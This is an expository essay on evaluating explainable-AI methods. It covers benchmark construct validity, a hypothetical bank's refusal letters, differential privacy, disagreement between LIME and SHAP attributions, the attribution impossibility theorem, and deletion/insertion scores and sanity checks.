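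AI evaluation has a poor record on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. Just over half offered evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These benchmarks cover abilities and safety in general, not explainability specifically, but explainability is at least as abstract as most of the concepts they test.

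Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts less similarly. The accuracy rankings on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, were closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

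In a subset of the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that using the same scoring format predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did. They are cautious about the cause, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions, and sound tests of different dimensions may disagree.

The reset test could go wrong in much the same way. An applicant with an estimate of 16% is so close to the 15% limit that resetting almost any two features might secure the loan. A bank whose refusals were mostly borderline could therefore get a high score even if the reasons in its letters were random. An assessor could catch this by running the test again with randomly chosen reasons. If the score barely dropped, the test would not be measuring the quality of the explanations.

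According to Wallach, Desai, Pangakis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, part of the trouble is that AI researchers tend to jump straight from a broad concept to a test. The paper calls for a step in between, where people write down which version of the concept they mean. For the bank, "explainable" might become "names the features that would have to change for the applicant to get the loan" before anyone designs the reset test. A consumer group could object to that definition without knowing any statistics.

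NIST says there is enough research on how to demonstrate construct validity (that a test measures what it is meant to measure) to support standards work. So a committee may be able to standardise how to validate tests of explanations before it has such a test.

### Thresholds and gaming

A score of 0.70 on the reset test means that for 30% of refusals, resetting the two named features would not have secured the loan. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, that is 3,000 refusal letters. A wrong explanation could lead an applicant to spend a year paying off the wrong debt, while an engineer who uses the same explanations to look for bugs might lose an afternoon. Sovrano and colleagues ask for metrics that are "goal-aware", meaning flexible enough for the different needs of the people who receive explanations.

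A committee could decide how many misdirected applicants are tolerable and then find the score that keeps the number below that limit. This requires evidence about what applicants do with letters of different quality, without which a threshold of 0.70 is arbitrary.

Once passing a test has commercial value, companies will also optimize for the test itself. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that every new metric for explanations should come with a short form that includes a description of how a method could score well without improving. Its worked example is a test that removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence falls. A method could score well on this test by picking inputs whose removal makes a picture look unnatural, which can lower the model's confidence even if it didn't rely on those inputs.

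The reset test is even easier to cheat. Four features make only six pairs, so a bank could try all six and report any pair that turns the refusal into an approval, even if other features raised the estimate more. A dishonest lender could also build a system that recognises test cases and handles them differently, much as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

Assessors can make it harder for companies to tailor their systems to a test by choosing their own test cases and keeping them secret. The method has to stay public, or nobody can reproduce the result. A more exact description of the method will help laboratories agree, but it will also help companies tailor their systems to the test. I don't see a way to avoid this completely, though fresh test cases should reduce the problem.

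### Tests with and without people

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which Gipiškis and Kurasova adopt for their form. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a proxy test without people, such as the reset test. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often lay people, on a simplified task. For example, volunteers might read a letter and predict whether the model would approve a changed application. *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users doing real tasks, such as refused applicants deciding whether to apply again.

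The levels have almost opposite strengths:

| Condition | Proxy test, no people | Lay people, simplified task | Real users, real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined measurand | Easy, because a formula can fix it | Possible, for example the share of correct predictions | Possible, but results also depend on the setting |
| Known answer | Only for models with known workings | Yes for predictions, since the assessor can run the model | Rarely, because the best decision is often unclear |
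| Agreement between laboratories | Good, once the method fixes every detail | Needs large and similar groups of people | Difficult, because users and workplaces differ |
| Construct validity | Weak without further evidence | Better, though the task is artificial | Best, if the study picks the right outcome |
| Threshold tied to a purpose | Hard, because the score has no direct consequence | Hard, for much the same reason | Easiest, because mistakes have a visible cost |
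| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Moderate, since persuasive wording may raise some scores | Strongest, if success means a better decision |

Gipiškis and Kurasova, who reviewed eleven surveys, report that researchers use proxy tests the most and that a common mistake is to draw conclusions about people from purely technical scores. Studies with human participants aren't necessarily valid either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or long-winded text, or improve only the narrow part of a skill that the study tests.

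No level meets all six conditions by itself, but a committee could combine levels. Doctors treat high blood pressure partly because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, so a simple measurement can substitute for an outcome that takes years to observe. A proxy test could do the same for explanations if studies of real applicants showed that higher-scoring letters led to better decisions.

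### Differential privacy

Privacy was also a vague concept, and part of it now has a measurand. Suppose the bank wants to publish statistics about its borrowers without exposing any one of them. It can add random noise to the results. The procedure *M* is *differentially private* with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

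**Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]**

Adding or removing one borrower can make any published result more likely by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outsider learns very little about whether a particular person is in the data. With ε at 1 it is about 2.7, and with ε at 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Mathematicians can prove that a procedure satisfies the definition, and two of them who check the same proof should agree, so they don't need eight laboratories to confirm the result. Engineers still have to check that the software does what the proof assumes.

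Choosing ε remains hard. The formula doesn't determine whether 1 is safe enough for income data, and the guarantee weakens as releases accumulate, so ten releases at 1 can add up to 10. The bank also has to decide what "one person's data" means. If it protects each loan record separately at ε = 1, a borrower with three loans gets a guarantee of only ε = 3. A proof doesn't settle these questions, so evaluating such guarantees still requires guidance, which NIST has published as SP 800-226.

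The definition also doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. The bank could publish a finding that satisfies it, such as that people in one occupation often default, and a member of that occupation might be harmed as a result. Still, critics know exactly what the guarantee leaves out. Explainability has no accepted equivalent of ε, so people argue about thresholds before they have agreed what the number would measure.

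### Standards that measure nothing

Many standards are useful even though they include no measure of quality. Vocabularies help people write contracts, and standards for managing organisations that use AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, require companies to assign responsibilities and review risks. The process standard imagined for the bank could help in the same way, especially if it also required the bank to test its letters before sending them and to investigate complaints. A bank that did all this would probably send better letters.

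A rule that cooks must heat meat to a certain temperature governs conduct, and inspectors can enforce it without counting bacteria. The rule works because laboratories have already measured what that temperature does to bacteria. Nobody has comparable evidence that naming an explanation method or holding a review makes a refusal letter more faithful to the model.

Conduct rules could help produce that evidence, especially if they required companies to publish their test results and the details another laboratory would need to repeat the tests. Meanwhile, a certificate could truthfully state that the bank had checked its letters in the prescribed way, but not that the reasons in them were correct.

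## Do different methods explain the same decision in the same way?

The reset test checks the two main reasons in a refusal letter, but the bank has to find those reasons first. If its model is a neural network, engineers would probably run a feature attribution method and copy the two highest-ranked features into the letter. They can choose from dozens of methods, and popular ones often rank the same applicant's features differently. Some of this disagreement is noise that more computing time would reduce. The rest would remain even if every method worked as designed, because the methods define a feature's contribution differently.

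### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated curve can look nearly straight close up. To explain the bank's refusal with LIME, the software would:

1. make a few thousand altered copies of the applicant, each with some features switched away from the applicant's own values;
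2. run the model on every copy and record the estimate;
3. give each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the applicant;
4. fit a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded estimates, so that errors on the most similar copies count most.

The coefficients in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

***L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)**

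where *f* is the bank's model, π is the set of weights, *L* is the weighted error of *g* as an imitation of *f*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of features.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no such formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

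A rough explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. An engineer can tell from this that the classifier is broken without knowing the exact coefficient on "Posting".

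### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. For attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The calculation starts from a *baseline*, the reference value that stands in for an input while someone measures its contribution. The software sets every feature to its baseline value, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. For feature *i*, the result is

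**φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]**

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

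In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular SHAP family of methods on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* means that the contributions and the baseline output add up to the model's actual output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets no credit. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination of features, its credit doesn't fall. With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

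The theorem singles out one answer only after somebody has decided what *v* means, and that decision can change the answer completely. The theorem therefore does not by itself settle whether a committee should adopt Shapley values.

### One refusal, five answers

Suppose a lender's rule is to refuse any applicant who has missed payments or high debt. The rule outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The applicant in question has both problems, and the baseline applicant has neither.

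Adding either problem alone to the baseline changes the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a credit of 1. Removing either one alone from the applicant changes nothing, because the other is still enough for a refusal, so each gets 0. Shapley values average the credit over the two possible orders of adding the problems. Missed payments and debt each get 1 when added first and 0 when added second, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

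If the baseline is instead an applicant who already has missed payments, the output starts at 1, because the lender would refuse that person too. It stays at 1 as the features are switched, so both Shapley values are 0.

The coefficients LIME gives depend on how quickly a copy's weight shrinks as problems are removed. Suppose the software tries all four combinations of the two problems and halves a copy's weight for each problem removed. The best-fitting formula gives each problem a coefficient of one third. If all four copies counted equally, the coefficient would be one half, and if each removal cut the weight to a tenth, it would be about 0.09. The formula with coefficients of one third returns 1.11 for an applicant whose true output is 1, which violates local accuracy.

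| Calculation | Missed payments | High debt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one problem to the baseline | 1 | 1 | Would this problem alone be enough for a refusal? |
| Remove one problem from the applicant | 0 | 0 | Would fixing only this problem reverse the refusal? |
| Shapley, baseline with neither | ½ | ½ | What is this problem's share of the difference from someone with neither? |
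| Shapley, baseline with missed payments | 0 | 0 | What is its share of the difference from someone with missed payments? |
| LIME, weight halved at each removal | ⅓ | ⅓ | What is the slope of the best simple formula nearby? |

These numbers are all calculated correctly, and everyone in this example has access to the model, but an applicant could still badly misread some of them. They might take the half credits to mean that paying off the debt gets them halfway to a loan, when they would still be refused until the missed payments were gone too.

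Real baselines usually contain many people, so there is also a choice about whose values replace a feature that the software treats as absent. They can come from all customers, or only from customers who resemble the applicant in the features still present. Suppose a model uses only debt, half of all customers have high debt, and the same half, and no one else, has missed payments. For an applicant with both problems, the first approach credits debt with one half and missed payments with 0. The second credits each with a quarter, even though the model doesn't use missed payments.

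Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, but then offered approximations that assume the features are independent, which leads back to the first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Income, debt and missed payments are rarely independent of one another.

### How often methods disagree in practice

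Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

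The interviewees mostly cared about the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they didn't treat a difference in numbers as disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Four compare the top few features of two explanations by counting the features that appear in both, those that also have the same rank, those that also have the same sign, and those that match on both rank and sign. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one method ranks missed payments first, debt second and income third, and another swaps the first two, the explanations share all three features but match on only one of three ranks and two of three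 pairs. The amount of disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the measure.

The experiments compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes. They covered eight models and four datasets:

- On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For those people, features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.
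- On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, disagreement was generally stronger.
- On news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in most pairs of explanations.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

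Random sampling can't account for much of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed the Shapley values exactly. The gradient methods also fell into two groups. Methods that measure the slope at the applicant's data point gave similar explanations, as did methods that multiply a slope by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. Explanations differed between the two groups, as one would expect if the groups measure different things.

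A further study asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When that happened, some preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition is unreliable here because a faithful explanation of a biased or broken model should look wrong.

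Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way of resolving them. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The group is small, but nobody in it described an agreed procedure.

### Reruns of one method

More recent work finds that a single method can also explain the same decision in different ways. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person, changing only the random sample of 100 other people used as the baseline. In one example from the German Credit dataset, the top three reasons for a refusal were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. On a second run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.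 The model was highly confident in the refusal both times.

That example is more extreme than the averages. With the same kind of neural network, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs on German Credit. On a larger lending dataset, two runs had different leading features 43% of the time. If the bank used SHAP this way, a customer who asked for the explanation twice could be given two different main reasons.

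Using more samples makes SHAP's explanations more consistent between runs, but it takes more computing time. One set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single high-end processor, even with only 100 people in the baseline. Hwang and colleagues also tried condensing the baseline into a few typical customers. This made the reruns agree much more, but it also changed what SHAP measured. On the larger lending dataset, the top three features differed from those based on the full data by more than the paper's threshold in 78% to 90% of cases.

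### Equally accurate models

The bank could also get a different explanation by choosing another model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP attributions for cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Attributions from models built from decision trees were more similar to each other (0.68 on average) than to those from logistic regression (0.42), which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does. For COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions under one tree model and age under logistic regression.

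Some of that gap may come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression. On five datasets where LIME was used for both kinds of model, the gap in average correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the SHAP study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's reliance on linear formulas, which makes different models look more alike.

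In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb found much less disagreement on data about house prices and wine. They trained 85 models for each dataset and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. Pairs of these models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of cases under SHAP, and in 3% or fewer under LIME. However, all the house-price models they kept belonged to one family, so they had less room to differ.

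Disagreement between models is a different problem from disagreement between methods. Two models may reject the same applicant based on different factors, and faithful explanations should then differ. An assessor testing the bank's actual model doesn't need to consider other models, but they may matter to the applicant, because the stated reason depends on the bank's choice of model as well as the applicant's history.

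A standard would also struggle to approve an explanation method for all models at once. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, argues that an explanation's stability depends on the combination of model and method. It describes medical imaging research in which explanations consistently had low reproducibility across network designs. On this evidence, an assessor would have to test each method separately with each type of model.

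### When methods agree

When several methods agree on an explanation, that is some evidence in its favour, because the result is less likely to be an accident of one method. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on the German Credit dataset and found similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status. For other features or ranges of values, the methods could disagree on the size or even the direction of a feature's effect.

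Methods that agree can still all be wrong. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore ask for two kinds of robustness. Each method should first give consistent explanations in related cases, and then different methods should agree. Methods that meet both requirements could still share a flaw. For example, LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial applicants, some of whom could hardly exist, and the model's odd behaviour on those applicants could distort both explanations.

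Another option is to train the model so that its explanations agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This could be a real improvement if the training makes the model simpler. But a bank could use the same technique just to pass an agreement test, and its letters might be no more useful to applicants.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average baseline output. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model merely adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, have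 both properties.

Suppose a model uses only debt and estimates 10% for the baseline applicant, who owes $2,000, and 22% for our applicant, who owes $8,000. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 12 percentage points to debt. If the estimate rises steadily between the two amounts, paying off $500 would lower it. If it instead climbs to 25% at $7,500 and then falls to 22% at $8,000, the same payment would raise it. The attribution is 12 points in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether the payment would help.

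Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen for any applicant, any feature and any two patterns of nearby behaviour. They make two further assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the range of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, as it does for reasonably large neural networks. Someone who then uses the attribution alone to decide between the two patterns faces the limit

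**specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity**

Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first pattern when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second pattern is true. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which is enough to reach the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that SHAP misleads people about any particular bank's model, and training might rarely produce the awkward functions used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, using each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The theorem therefore seems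 relevant to ordinary networks, although the experiments used small ones and only 20 examples per model.

Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It applies only to methods that have both completeness and linearity. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes.

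The theorem also doesn't rule out testing the model directly. To find out whether paying off $500 would help, an engineer can enter the lower debt and read the new estimate. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to a group of ten features. Their test would never label an insensitive model as sensitive, and it would detect over 90% of the sensitive ones.

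*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. In the two-problem refusal, a grouped explanation could give missed payments and debt a joint credit of 1 without dividing it between them.

Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate attribution methods into giving misleading explanations.

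### Fixing the question first

If the methods answer different questions, a committee could choose the question before it looks at methods. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed" until someone states the assumptions behind each. They trace the differences to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- what the method compares the input with;
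- which path it follows between the two;
- which altered inputs count as nearby;
- what total the method shares out as it works back through a network.

One proposal is a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as which baseline was used. A process standard could include something like it fairly soon, and two assessors could agree on whether a bank had filled it in. The bank would still have to decide which baseline to use, because the checklist covers only reporting.

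Bilodeau and colleagues go further and recommend defining the task precisely, then looking for a method that solves it directly. For refused applicants, a committee might define the task as finding the smallest set of features that would reverse the refusal if they were reset to a given list of values. In the two-problem case, the answer is both features, and there is no need to divide credit between them. The bank's own model has four features, so an engineer could try all 15 combinations of resets in less than a second. Two laboratories with the same model and the same list of values would get the same answer.

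A statistician can't write that list of values alone. For example, resetting debt to the average for all customers may describe a change that a poor applicant could never make. Checking every combination also becomes impossible when the input is a photograph with a million pixels. The question also suits applicants better than auditors or engineers. Schuster and Boge defend having different explanations for different purposes, which would mean several standards, each with its own question. That seems more promising than one standard for all explanations, but it would take more work.

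### Using a simpler model instead

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanation of opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. The lender with the two-problem rule could tell the applicant, "We refuse anyone with missed payments or high debt, and you have both." That is the whole rule, so there is nothing left for LIME or SHAP to estimate. Stating it would also help the lender meet a legal duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

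The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate, and the evidence on this is mixed. Krishna and colleagues report these accuracies on new cases:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| German Credit | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression ties for first place on COMPAS and trails the best model on German Credit by one point, or two of the 200 applicants in the test. But neither comparison is very demanding. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would score around 0.70. In the COMPAS data, the models predicted the risk group assigned by another algorithm, not whether the defendants reoffended.

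Over the 24 datasets in Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression averaged 0.792 and the tree models between 0.818 and 0.827. For a bank with 10,000 applications a year, a gap that size would mean roughly 260 to 350 extra mistakes. On the house-price and wine data used by Spieker and colleagues, no linear model came within 15% of the lowest error. How much worse a simpler model performs therefore depends on the task, and a bank can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records.

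Simple models can also mislead. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model can have too many features to follow. A scorecard accurately shows the applicant how it works, but that doesn't explain why the applicant might fail to repay. A scorecard with different features could predict equally well and give a different, equally truthful reason.

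Even so, Rudin's advice is hard to improve on for a lender with four features and a scorecard that performs about as well as its neural network. A company whose product analyzes scans or generates text would find it harder to follow, although Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could work. Developers who keep a complex model still have to decide which attribution method to trust, and researchers have devised scores to help them.

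## Can the quality of an explanation be scored?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of automatic scores for explanations, so a bank choosing between LIME and SHAP could in principle score both methods and use the one that does better. The scores are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The two most popular can reverse the ranking of the methods when someone changes a setting that has no agreed value, and others conflict because they measure different qualities. Tests on models with known workings are more dependable, but the bank can't run them on its own neural network, whose workings are unknown.

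### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced both of the popular scores alongside a new method for explaining image classifiers. They needed an automatic test because their photographs came with no record of where the relevant objects were. To calculate the *deletion* score for a picture that a model labels "dog", the software:

1. ranks the pixels by the importance that the explanation gives them;
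2. replaces the most important pixels with a baseline, such as black, and records the model's confidence in "dog";
3. replaces the next most important pixels, records the confidence again, and continues until no original pixels remain;
4. plots the confidence against the share of pixels replaced and measures the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because, according to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), the confidence should drop fast if the top-ranked pixels caused the prediction. The *insertion* score reverses the process. The software starts from an all-baseline picture and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

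The choice of baseline can determine which explanation scores higher, even for a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender's risk score is 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* is the number of missed payments and *b* is debt in thousands of dollars. An applicant with one missed payment and $2,000 of debt has a risk score of 7. One explanation ranks missed payments first, and another ranks debt first.

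With a baseline of zero for both features, removing debt first leaves an output of 3 and removing missed payments first leaves 4. The output falls further when debt goes first, so the ranking that puts debt first scores better. But the lender might prefer a typical customer as the baseline, someone with no missed payments and $1,500 of debt. Then removing missed payments first leaves 4 and removing debt first leaves 6, so the ranking that puts missed payments first scores better.

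| Baseline | Output when missed payments go first | Output when debt goes first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 7, then 4, then 0 | 7, then 3, then 0 | Debt first |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1.5 | 7, then 4, then 3 | 7, then 6, then 3 | Missed payments first |

Adding the insertion score doesn't help, because it gives the same winner as deletion in each row. Neither row contains a mistake. The applicant's debt adds four points compared with someone who owes nothing but only one compared with the typical customer, while the missed payment adds three points in both cases.

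Some attribution methods necessarily produce one of these rankings. *Saliency* ranks features by how steeply the output rises with each of them, which is 3 for missed payments and 2 for debt. *Gradient-Input* multiplies that slope by the feature's value, which gives 3 for missed payments and 4 for debt. A committee that wrote the zero baseline into a standard would be choosing Gradient-Input over Saliency for this applicant, perhaps without realising it.

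Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this. For any linear model, Gradient-Input gets the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero, as do Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which covers up one part of the input at a time. A baseline that adds random noise favours a different order. (Their proof for the noise baseline has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the features, so the best order starts with the smallest weights and not, as they have it, with the largest. The best order still changes with the baseline.)

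### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues also tested real networks, using more than 20,000 explanations and 11 baselines. The baselines included adding noise, filling the gap with a single value such as the average, blurring or shuffling the surrounding area, and keeping only part of the image's frequency content. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the deletion score's ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed greatly with the baseline. The rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

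The insertion score gave steadier rankings on ResNet50, but for a bad reason. It starts from a picture that is nothing but baseline, and on average 80% of the score built up while the picture was still *out of distribution*, meaning too unlike the training images for the network's output to be reliable. A method therefore scores well on insertion mainly by quickly making the picture resemble the training images. The deletion score builds up mainly on more ordinary pictures.

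A network may detect a class in a picture that looks blank to a person. When Picard and colleagues replaced whole photographs with baselines, the networks still confidently predicted a class in most cases. A good baseline should remove the information in a region while keeping the picture ordinary enough for the network to handle. None of the existing baselines did both well, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger pictures.

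Using an image generator to fill the deleted part of an image with something realistic can give a correct explanation a bad score. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly ranks the snow first. The software deletes the snow, but the generator paints in more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a snowy landscape. The network's confidence stays high, so the explanation scores badly.

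Picard and colleagues propose a baseline tailored to each network. An optimisation procedure searches for an image that sends no signal into the network's final layer. The resulting images removed information more effectively than the older baselines while staying closer to the training data. This is an improvement, but nobody can check whether the new baseline ranks the attribution methods correctly, because nobody knows the true reasons behind these networks' predictions. It would also be awkward to standardise. Every model would need its own baseline, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best image, so two laboratories might use different baselines for the same model.

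Blücher and colleagues had earlier proposed a seemingly simpler remedy, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. In their tests, the result depended less on the baseline. Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 baselines and 12 methods and found the rankings as unstable as before. They think the earlier tests left out the baselines that remove the most information.

### Sanity checks on methods and scores

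Doubts about how to judge explanations are about as old as these scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no baseline. The tester replaces a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. If an explanation stayed the same after the lender's weights of 3 and 2 were replaced with random numbers, it could hardly be about the lender's model.

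A second test is to train a network on data with shuffled labels, so it can't learn any real connection between images and labels. Again, the explanations should change. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on three image classifiers, and Guided Grad-CAM failed both. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, also lists Guided Backpropagation among the methods whose explanations barely depend on the model or its training data. It adds that these methods had performed well on other measures, which is a serious reason to doubt those measures.

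Passing these tests doesn't prove that a method is good, though failing can reveal a bad one. A method that always listed the features in reverse order of importance would pass the first test, because its list would change along with the weights. Failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed the paper's modified version of the test, which used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

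Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) then tested the scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used reliability checks from psychology, such as whether a score ranks methods in a similar order from one picture to the next and whether scores that supposedly measure the same thing agree. The scores were unreliable for the network they tested, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the scores, the attribution methods or the network, because every result depends on all three. They advise developers to use several scores and try to understand the differences. That is reasonable for a researcher, but an assessor with two conflicting scores still has to pass or fail the bank.

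### Conflicting criteria

Agreement on a baseline would not end the conflicts. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with missed payments or high debt, and its letter to an applicant with both problems might mention only the missed payments. One common criterion, *sufficiency*, keeps the stated reason and resets everything else to the baseline. The applicant is still refused, so the letter gets a perfect score. Another, *comprehensiveness*, resets only the stated reason. The applicant is still refused because of the debt, so the letter gets zero, the same score as if it had named something irrelevant.

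*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a constructed case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria. The third criterion is *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the output changes an explanation predicts and the actual changes. The model in this case has four features and an output of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the output.

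| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

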